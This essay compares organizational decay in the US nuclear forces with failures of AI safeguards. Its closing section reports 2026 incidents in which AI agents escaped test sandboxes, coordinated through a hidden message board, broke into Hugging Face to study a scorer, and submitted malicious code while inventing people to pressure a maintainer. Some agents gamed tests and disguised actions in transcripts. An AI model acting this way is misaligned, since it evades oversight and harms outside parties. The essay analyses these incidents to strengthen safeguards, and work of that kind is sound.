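The peaks will probably come later, since Sentinel will not fly until 2028. Assigning launch officers and maintenance crews to only one system should reduce the risk of someone following the wrong procedure. Guards will not have that protection, although their group has the smallest planned increase.

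The guards' training also depends on a mock Sentinel silo in Utah. The Air Force has to build it and run tests there before it can write the security rules and teach them to the guards. Officials said each step could take a year or more. When GAO reported in September 2025, construction had not begun and had no schedule.

Maintenance crews are the other concern. Officials estimate that it takes about six years to train a missile maintainer fully, but reviewers found in 2014 that new technicians could transfer after three. The delay gives the Air Force more time to prepare people, provided it recruits them well before they are needed and keeps them.

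Managers of the old missile told GAO that it was performing well and that they had enough missiles to meet their requirements until 2050, but they were less sure about the electronics on the ground. Parts for test flights are also running short, so in 2020 the defense secretary allowed the Air Force to conduct fewer flights each year. These flights are a critical source of evidence about the missile's reliability, so the Air Force is learning less from testing as the missile gets older.

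The conversion will also make nuclear work less routine, because crews will have to take missiles out of service at some silos while keeping enough others on alert. The Minot flight took place during a similar job, the retirement of a type of cruise missile. But the ICBM force is better protected against that mistake because it never stopped requiring signatures for warhead transfers.

The Air Force has at least given the transition clear leaders. In 2023, at the direction of Congress, AFGSC created an office under a two-star general to guide it, and in 2024 the Air Force put the Minuteman and Sentinel program offices under one executive. In late October 2026, Air Force Under Secretary Matt Lohmeier visited Minot to assess progress, according to Minot Daily News' *Under secretary of Air Force visits Minot AFB* (2026).

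Officials told GAO that they managed the risks of the transition through nine separate forums, but GAO found no single plan for deciding which risks mattered most or who should deal with them. The Pentagon agreed in 2025 that the Air Force should write one. In February 2026, GAO still listed the missing plan as a problem.

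## Which theories of organizational decay fit the record?

The reviewers of 2008 and 2014 believed that the nuclear force had once been careful and had gradually become less so. Safety researchers have several theories of how this happens, and most explain the shortened checks at Minot better than the cheating at Malmstrom, where officers knew they were breaking a rule. Former missileers say crews were already cheating in the 1970s, so the force may never have been as careful as the reviewers thought.

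### Normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan developed this idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a joint in a booster rocket failed. Many people thought NASA managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to their schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which people break a rule after weighing the gain against the likely penalty.

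Vaughan reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward and blamed the Challenger disaster on mistakes rather than misconduct, finding that managers had broken no NASA rules. Boosters sometimes came back damaged. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as a greater risk, then found a local cause, fixed it and classified the risk as acceptable. The next few flights usually went well, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and so came to accept more damage over time.

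People now use the term "normalization of deviance" more broadly. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* applies it to departures from safety protocols, but NASA's managers had followed their protocols and had come to accept damage to the hardware.

In this strict sense, the theory fits the missile-parts depot at Hill better than it fits Minot. Auditors repeatedly reported problems at the depot, and officials responded with local corrections or reminders. NASA's engineers had likewise treated each damaged booster as a separate problem, though they studied the damage far more carefully. Crews at Minot had little to explain away because they had almost no sign that their shortcuts were dangerous.

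Vaughan's theory fits one important part of the Minot story. The Air Force's decision to give up signed transfers for bomber weapons was official and had once made sense, much like the decisions at NASA.

### Practical drift

In April 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, blamed what he called practical drift, which Princeton University Press defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." Each unit adapts the rules to its own work but assumes that other units still follow the original ones. This usually does no harm until the units suddenly have to rely on one another.

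Snook's theory fits Minot very well. Crews there had changed their procedures to save time, and the Defense Science Board found that nobody above the wing had adequately reviewed the changes. The navigator from Barksdale then did his squadron's usual spot check on missiles another wing had prepared. Raaberg thought either wing might have caught the error if it had done the whole job, and Snook's theory suggests why neither did. People can learn to work around their own unit's habits, but they know much less about another unit's.

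The theory explains less well why some people drift and others don't. Barksdale's aircrews had come to accept spot checks, while a convoy crew at the same base followed the full procedure and found the warheads.

### Pressure toward the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain where the pressure to cut corners comes from. He pictured work within three limits: the organization fails if costs rise too far, people cannot cope if the workload rises too far, and accidents happen if risk rises too far. Managers try to save money and workers try to save effort, and both move the work toward the safety limit, which is hard to see. In a diagram caption reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), he predicted that under strong pressure "behaviour will very likely migrate toward the boundary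 of acceptable performance."

Both kinds of pressure affected the nuclear force. Air Combat Command chose to fly the missiles to Barksdale because it was faster and cheaper, and Minot's crews overlapped two jobs to save time. The model also helps explain the trouble after 2008. The Air Force moved the work away from the safety limit by adding checks and inspections, but did not supply enough experienced people to do them. The extra work pushed airmen toward the limit of what they could manage and gave them a reason to save effort where inspectors were least likely to look.

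Workload explains less of the cheating at Malmstrom, where most of the officers could have passed honestly but wanted higher scores. Missile units also lost staff and money after the Cold War but kept signing for warheads, so pressure does not weaken every control.

The model is also hard to test, because almost any shortcut looks afterward like a way to save money or effort. A fair test would first measure the pressure on several units, then check whether those under the most pressure took more shortcuts. Neither inquiry into the Minot flight did this.

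### The missileers who knew

The Malmstrom officers who texted test answers knew that cheating was forbidden. They come closer to Vaughan's amoral calculators than anyone at Minot does, since a perfect score could help an officer's career and the risk of getting caught seemed small.

Normalization probably explains why many crews had come to expect informal help on tests. Once officers regard a hint as normal, texting the whole answer is a smaller step. But the organized sharing of answers also took a deliberate choice by each person who joined in.

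The distinction affects the remedy because punishment deters people who calculate but does little to change the behavior of people who believe they are acting normally. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found that people had carefully weighed the likely gains and losses in only two. She accepts that punishment can be appropriate, but warns that misconduct tends to recur if the conditions behind it stay the same. Removing nine leaders at Malmstrom was therefore less likely to prevent a repetition than making the monthly test pass/fail.

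### Reason's layers and the missing history

Lieutenant General Holmes's team applied a theory by the psychologist James Reason to the cheating. Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* lists budget cuts and unrealistic expectations among the management decisions that can lead to an accident.

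Minot looks like a textbook case of Reason's theory, although a faulty schedule, not chance, lined up the holes in its defenses. The theory allows for this, since one bad decision by managers can open holes in several layers. Its weakness is that investigators can nearly always find holes after an accident but have much more trouble predicting which ones will line up.

The comparison works less well for cheating, because someone who wants to cheat looks for gaps in a layer of defense, while an honest mistake gets through by luck. At Malmstrom, these gaps included phones in the testing area and leaders who rarely watched the classroom.

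Fujii-Takamoto, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, criticized the team's choice of Reason's theory in his master's thesis at Air University. He argued that the investigators had blamed the missile force's leaders for a problem that the whole Air Force had created over decades, through its decisions about budgets, organization and careers. He preferred a method by the management scholars Lee Bolman and Terrence Deal that examines an organization's structure, treatment of people, internal politics and culture.

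Fujii-Takamoto was right that the investigation left out most of this history. But Wilson had asked Holmes to examine the missile force, not the Air Force's priorities since the Cold War. Reason's theory did not prevent the team from looking further back. The thesis is also a weak test of the two methods, because Fujii-Takamoto set out to prove the value of the one he preferred, had little experience of the missile force and took most of his facts from the investigation he was criticizing.

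He describes the scandal as the result of nearly 25 years of neglect, yet traces the culture of inspections and perfection to Strategic Air Command (SAC). If SAC created that culture, later neglect may have made it worse but cannot have started it.

### Normal accidents or high reliability?

Theories of drift and failed defenses leave open whether any organization can handle dangerous technology safely for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and one leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants with very good safety records, which they credited to leaders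 who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and a willingness to learn from errors. Their view became known as high-reliability theory.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, even though the absence of any accidental detonation seemed to favor the Berkeley group. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Air Force hurried the first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom onto alert without completing the normal safety checks. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for training appeared on live warning screens.

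Sagan concluded that the evidence fit Perrow's view better. He also stressed that people in an organization have careers and loyalties to protect, so they may hide mistakes from their superiors. Leaders may prefer to blame an operator, not the system. Extra checks can make people less careful, because each person expects someone else to catch the error.

Sagan's warning about extra checks fits the Minot flight much better than Perrow's theory of normal accidents, although the last check, at Barksdale, did work. The flight was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, because the steps followed a simple order and the crews had many hours to look through the small window on each missile.

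High-reliability theory explains why the missile submarines, which kept more of their leaders' attention, performed better than the bombers. It has more trouble explaining Malmstrom, where missileers were sharing answers by late 2011 even though the Air Force had given nuclear work more attention from generals, more inspections and more checks after 2008. Sagan's account of people hiding things from their superiors fits the cheating well. The Berkeley group could reply that the Air Force had adopted only part of their formula, which also requires learning from errors, and that an organization cannot do this if admitting an error damages a career.

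The Charleston case raises a similar difficulty. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the official investigators held up the Navy's nuclear propulsion program as a model for NASA. Within a few years, instructors in that program were sharing stolen exam answers. The cheating doesn't show that the program's reactors were unsafe, but even in a widely admired organization, leaders learned much less from a test than they thought.

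### Was there ever a golden age?

Earlier accidents make it hard to accept fully the Defense Science Board's claim, made after the Minot flight, that the nuclear force had performed "with the needed competence for decades." In January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from detonating. In September 1980 an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool socket that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later, killing another airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo.

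SAC moved and flew its weapons far more often than the Air Force did later, so it had many more chances for an accident. That helps explain the Goldsboro accident, but it explains much less about the one at Damascus, which began during ordinary maintenance. A maintenance crew's mistake also damaged a missile in Colorado in 2014, but did far less harm.

Cheating may be just as old. Bruce Blair, who served on a missile crew at Malmstrom in the early 1970s and later became a researcher at Princeton, told PBS NewsHour that all of the hundreds of missile officers he had known had "cribbed" at some time. In his day they looked over one another's shoulders, because a single wrong answer meant failing the test and facing a harsh process afterward. He told the Center for Public Integrity that he had cheated too, and that sleeping on duty had been widespread for decades.

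Other former missileers support parts of his account. Edward Warren said an instructor told him about the cheating in 2009, before he began his first missile job, according to WRVO's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014). That was two years before the earliest cheating that investigators could document. The Week reported that the practice went back three decades.

Blair's account of cheating in the 1970s is believable as a description of the crews he knew. He wanted the United States to scrap its land-based missiles, which might have biased him, but the account does not help his case. He argued that crews had lost motivation because their mission was obsolete, and the end of the Cold War cannot explain cheating in the 1970s. He was also admitting his own misconduct. Still, one man's memory cannot establish how common cheating was across the force.

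Blair thought the missileers of 2014 were as capable and dedicated as his own generation but lacked its sense of purpose, and he saw "something of a decline of discipline." Former officers told The Week that demands for perfection had grown in recent years. One recalled that the test on missile-safety procedures had been open-book a decade earlier. Blair's experience suggests that such demands were not new, so they may have eased for a time and then returned.

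### When better detection looks like decline

In July 2008 three missile crew members at Minot fell asleep while in possession of launch codes. Fujii-Takamoto lists this among the signs of a growing crisis. If Blair is right about earlier crews, the main change may have been that outsiders heard about it. Launch-center veterans likewise told the Center for Public Integrity that crews had long left blast doors open, a practice that made national news in 2013.

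The problem is simple to state:

reported cases = actual cases × share discovered.

Reported cases can rise because people behave worse or because scrutiny increases, and after 2007 inspectors, journalists and criminal investigators all looked harder. Cheating by text message also left a record, unlike glancing at a neighbor's paper.

Removals from nuclear duty show how ambiguous such figures can be. According to the Center for Public Integrity, commanders removed nearly 4 percent of the nuclear workforce each year around 1992, for reasons that included drug use, negligence and poor health. By 2007 the rate was 1.83 percent:

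1.83/4 ≈ 0.46.

The removals alone are not enough to tell whether the workforce had become more or less reliable. It had become much more reliable if commanders applied the same rules and found the same share of problems in both periods, but less reliable if the share they found or acted on in 2007 was less than 46 percent of the earlier share.

Colonels replaced generals in key nuclear posts, inspectors became less experienced, and the Air Force gave up signed transfers for bomber weapons and its central database of missile parts. These changes are the strongest evidence of decline and the best reply to skeptics, because they do not depend on counts of misconduct or on how hard anyone looked for mistakes.

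The record shows that the bomber force and the supply system lost expertise and controls, but not that airmen skipped more checks in 2007 than in 1980. Giving up signatures and serial-number checks still made the force more vulnerable, because these safeguards are useful even if crews have always been careless at times.

The missile crews' tests give much weaker support to the argument for decline. Garamone reported in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* that the first missileers retested in January 2014 passed at about the historical rate. If earlier crews had raised that rate by cheating, the crews of 2014 may have known at least as much as their predecessors.

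### What would settle the question

Researchers would need records they could judge by one standard across the whole period. Old inspection grades would not be enough, because inspectors became stricter in 2008 and the military has kept the results secret since 2017.

| Evidence | If care declined after the Cold War | If the weakness was always there |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' notes on the same tasks, graded again by one standard | More faults per visit after 1992 | Similar numbers of faults throughout |
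| Answer sheets from old missileer tests | Signs of copying become more common | Signs of copying are already common in the 1970s |
| Anonymous surveys of former missileers, by years of service | Later crews report more cheating | Every generation reports about the same amount |
| Physical counts of missile parts against serial numbers | Few parts missing from the records in San Antonio, more at Hill | Similar gaps at both |
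| Accidents per weapon moved, for similar kinds of movement | The rate rises | The rate stays about the same |

Any surviving answer sheets would be especially useful, because pairs of officers who repeatedly chose the same wrong answers were probably copying. Matching correct answers are weak evidence of copying, since two officers who know the material will get most questions right.

Comparing the bomber and submarine forces would also help test whether neglect caused a decline. If it did, the bomber force should have worsened more than the submarine force, which kept its specialist organization. If both had similar numbers of faults before 1992 and changed by similar amounts afterward, the loss of SAC would explain much less than the 2008 panels believed.

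## What does this imply for keeping AI safeguards in force?

AI companies also depend on safeguards that must keep working through long periods when nothing seems to go wrong. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what the models produce, run risky tests on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and monitor those tests. In 2026 some of these safeguards failed during tests at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and at a British government institute. The failures shared several causes with the Minot flight, but unlike warheads, the AI systems also searched for gaps in their safeguards.

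### Normalization of deviance in AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has written an essay applying Diane Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that ignoring safety rules can work fine "until it doesn't." He recommended Rehberger's essay because it addressed a worry Willison had about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about this weakness before an attack caused real economic harm.

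This was an argument by analogy, and the failures of 2026 only partly support it. They arose from the models' own behavior during tests, not from an outsider's hidden instructions. They also happened to people whose job was to look for dangerous behavior, so indifference to safety does not explain them well.

### The failures of 2026

OpenAI's case was the largest. In July, during a test of hacking skill, its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past controls meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

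In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases it had found in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during similar tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, ran one hacking exercise 122 times. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

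| Organization | Earliest known activity | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | An internal team saw part of it in late May; security staff uncovered the break-in on July 19 and 20 |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Three cases disclosed on July 30; a fourth found in August |
| AISI | July 25, 2026 | July 28, 2026 |

### Checks that shared an assumption

Anthropic's cases are the closest to Minot. Its testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests online. One outside partner had built all four tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between the partner and the company. The false statement weakened two protections at once, because people saw less need to watch for outside activity and the model had less reason to limit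 its actions.

The first search for such cases was also too narrow. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed another group of tests that had been online. Staff noticed them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a case that had gone undetected since January.

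Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search was a better check because it did not depend on anyone's belief about which tests were online, much as a radiation detector at Minot would have worked whatever the schedule showed. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

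At OpenAI, many supposedly separate sandboxes got software from one internal service, using the same login. Agents used the service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, so a single weak point defeated both their separation from one another and their separation from the outside world. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls.

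Shared weaknesses are more dangerous when something is looking for them. As an illustration with an invented probability, suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap. If 1,200 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70 percent.

An agent that can tell the others what it found needs to succeed only once.

A model's own restraint is also a safeguard, and it too may rest on a mistaken belief. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the AISI exercise, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so correcting the belief would not have been enough. The investigators advised testers not to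 excuse bad behavior because a model seemed to think it was in a simulation.

### Exemptions that outlived their reasons

All three organizations had deliberately turned off some protections to learn the most a model could do, which filters that block hacking would have hidden. AISI also allowed internet access so agents could download tools. These settings were common in the industry, so the government tester and the companies had the same blind spot.

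AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The Air Force made a similar mistake with signed transfers for bomber weapons. Both kept an exemption after the conditions that justified it had changed. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, so it knew how to limit access. Open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

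OpenAI had left out more safeguards than the test required. It needed to measure the models' unfiltered hacking ability, but it could still have monitored the reasoning they wrote while working. It already did this for many training runs and for most internal use of its coding agents. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

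It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they were run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This test was also designed after the event, but its result suggests that OpenAI's customers had better protection than its own research network.

### When passing the test becomes the goal

In OpenAI's hacking test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

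Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required data without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

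Unlike Malmstrom's missileers, who could have passed honestly, many of these agents faced tasks that had no honest solution. Their situation was more like that of the US Army commanders who had more mandatory training than days to complete it. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for help or stopping. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable, though some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to finish the task properly.

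Training can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the result. The training process reinforced the cheating directly, whereas a career system that rewards perfect scores encourages cheating indirectly, through what officers hope to gain.

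Thresholds can also distort what a company tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in the private version Anthropic's best estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic had shown METR its doubts, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

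### Who could stop the test?

OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and the message board but let the test continue. |
| July 4 | Heavy use by the agents knocks out the software service. |
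| July 5 and 6 | Security staff take the service offline, cancel the agents' logins and block the routes they know about. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face. |

The leaders who handled the July 5 alarm did not understand why the message board mattered, although colleagues had seen agents using it more than five weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

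This problem differed from the Air Force's in 2007, when hardly any senior leader worked mainly on nuclear weapons. OpenAI had leaders responsible for security, but they lacked information that others in the company had. The maintenance chief's phone call at Minot went wrong in a similar way, because her colleague never told her why he had dismissed her warning.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This change is useful because it makes stopping the default. On June 27, staff found agents using the message board to move through the network, yet decided the test did not need to stop.

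### Will the new safeguards last?

OpenAI's first response in July lasted about two days. Staff fixed the faults they had found and restarted the tests, but agents found new faults within a day. NASA's engineers had likewise repaired each damaged booster without recognizing the wider danger.

The second response was much stronger. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic added a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI decided that testers must justify internet access each time.

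These measures are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether attention will last. The Air Force also acted energetically in the first year after Minot, and the earliest cheating that investigators documented at Malmstrom came four years after the flight. One place to look for decay is the response to alarms. If most alarms are false, staff may start dismissing them by habit and treating the 30-minute rule as a formality.

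OpenAI's technical report also called the break-in "an outlier scenario" that depended on a rare combination of events. The Air Force first described the Minot flight as isolated, but investigators then found the same loose practices elsewhere. OpenAI's own evidence suggests that the break-in, too, was part of a wider problem, since the company found that cheating and unauthorized messages had increased during training.

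### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear procedures change slowly, and the danger at Minot was that crews stopped following written rules that still made sense. In AI testing, people may follow the usual practice exactly while the models outgrow it, as happened at AISI. Strictly following checklists would not have prevented that failure, because the approved setup included internet access. AI organizations need to reconsider their rules regularly as well as follow them.

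AI companies also compete. OpenAI said its pause came at significant cost and delayed its research, while the Air Force had no rival that could overtake it during a month of retraining. Competition limits what AI companies disclose, too. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

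AI safety work may carry more prestige than missile duty did, because safety research can bring publications and professional recognition that missileers could not earn underground. But the failures of 2026 involved network settings, shared logins and misjudged alarms. Handling these is more like checking a missile's payload than writing a research paper, and a company could admire its safety researchers while neglecting the people who do this work.

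AI systems also differ in the record they leave. Investigators could not establish how often Minot's crews had skipped checks before August 2007, but Anthropic could reread months of past tests. Such records are imperfect, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI maintained that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive.

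AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectorate. A nuclear wing cannot refuse an inspection, and it can lose permission to do nuclear work if it fails one. METR, by contrast, examines companies by agreement. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine, excluded its own response from the inquiry and could redact nonpublic information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

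Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. Anthropic had even stronger rights over another review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.

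METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder. An official inspectorate could demand such access, but the nuclear record gives reason not to expect too much from one. Inspectors gave little warning of the Minot flight. Their grades are now secret, so in some ways the public learns more from METR's redacted reviews than from nuclear inspections.

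### Practices for AI organizations

A company could start by naming one senior person to keep safeguards in force, with the power to stop a test or a training run. The Navy's missile submarines kept a dedicated organization after the Cold War and fared better than the Air Force's bombers, which lost theirs. But the Charleston cheating ring operated under a four-star admiral, and missileers at Malmstrom cheated after the Air Force had created a new nuclear command. The person in charge therefore needs sources of information besides the managers who report to them.

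Checks should measure different things, not just be carried out by different people. Minot's four checks failed together, but Barksdale's convoy crew found the warheads because it looked inside the missiles. An AI tester could likewise have a program try to reach the internet from inside each sandbox before a run. That would probably have caught Anthropic's configuration mistake, but not the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents discovered. Catching those required monitoring during the test. Testers also have reason to choose such checks carefully, since the inspections the Air Force piled on after 2008 exhausted the people doing the work.

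Staff should be able to report small errors without punishment. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* recommends this approach, known as "just culture," for near misses as well as mistakes. Companies can also disclose small errors publicly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed relatively minor cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a fee to reach data.

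The silence about cheating at Malmstrom and the missileers' fear of talking to supervisors only indirectly support protecting people who report problems, because the nuclear force never properly tried it. The Charleston case complicates the argument, because the sailor who exposed the cheating ring came forward partly out of fear of getting caught. A sensible rule would protect people who report promptly and still punish those who hide a serious breach. People also need to see that the problems they report get fixed, because airmen stopped reporting old problems when nobody fixed them.

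Tests work better when careers do not depend on the score. Malmstrom's missileers performed well in the simulator, but their written scores were unreliable, and the Air Force responded by making the monthly test pass/fail. No published results show that this ended the cheating, and at Charleston people cheated on an exam they only had to pass. Some AI tests must have consequences because developers use them to help decide whether to release a model. Staff who would benefit from a release should not write or grade those tests, and developers should not use the same tests to reward models during training.

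Unannounced tests can show what people do on an ordinary day. During one at Minot, a crew failed the same missile checks nine weeks before the flight, but this did not lead to a fix in time. OpenAI plans to use its own models to test its network barriers continuously, which is valuable but does not test its staff. A company could also stage a convincing alarm without warning the people on call and see whether they stop the run.

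Managers then need to find out whether a repair worked. Hagel's reformers tried to do this for the nuclear forces, but officials sometimes wanted to close actions before solving the problems behind them. Anthropic did better when it checked that its wider search could find the four cases it already knew about. Still, four successes are few. A search that catches only half of such cases would find all four about 6 percent of the time:

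0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06.

Staged cases, planted by someone outside the monitoring team, would give a better estimate. If the monitors caught 30 out of 30 staged cases, the company could be fairly confident that they catch at least 90 percent of similar cases, though perhaps they would catch fewer of the kinds nobody thought to stage.
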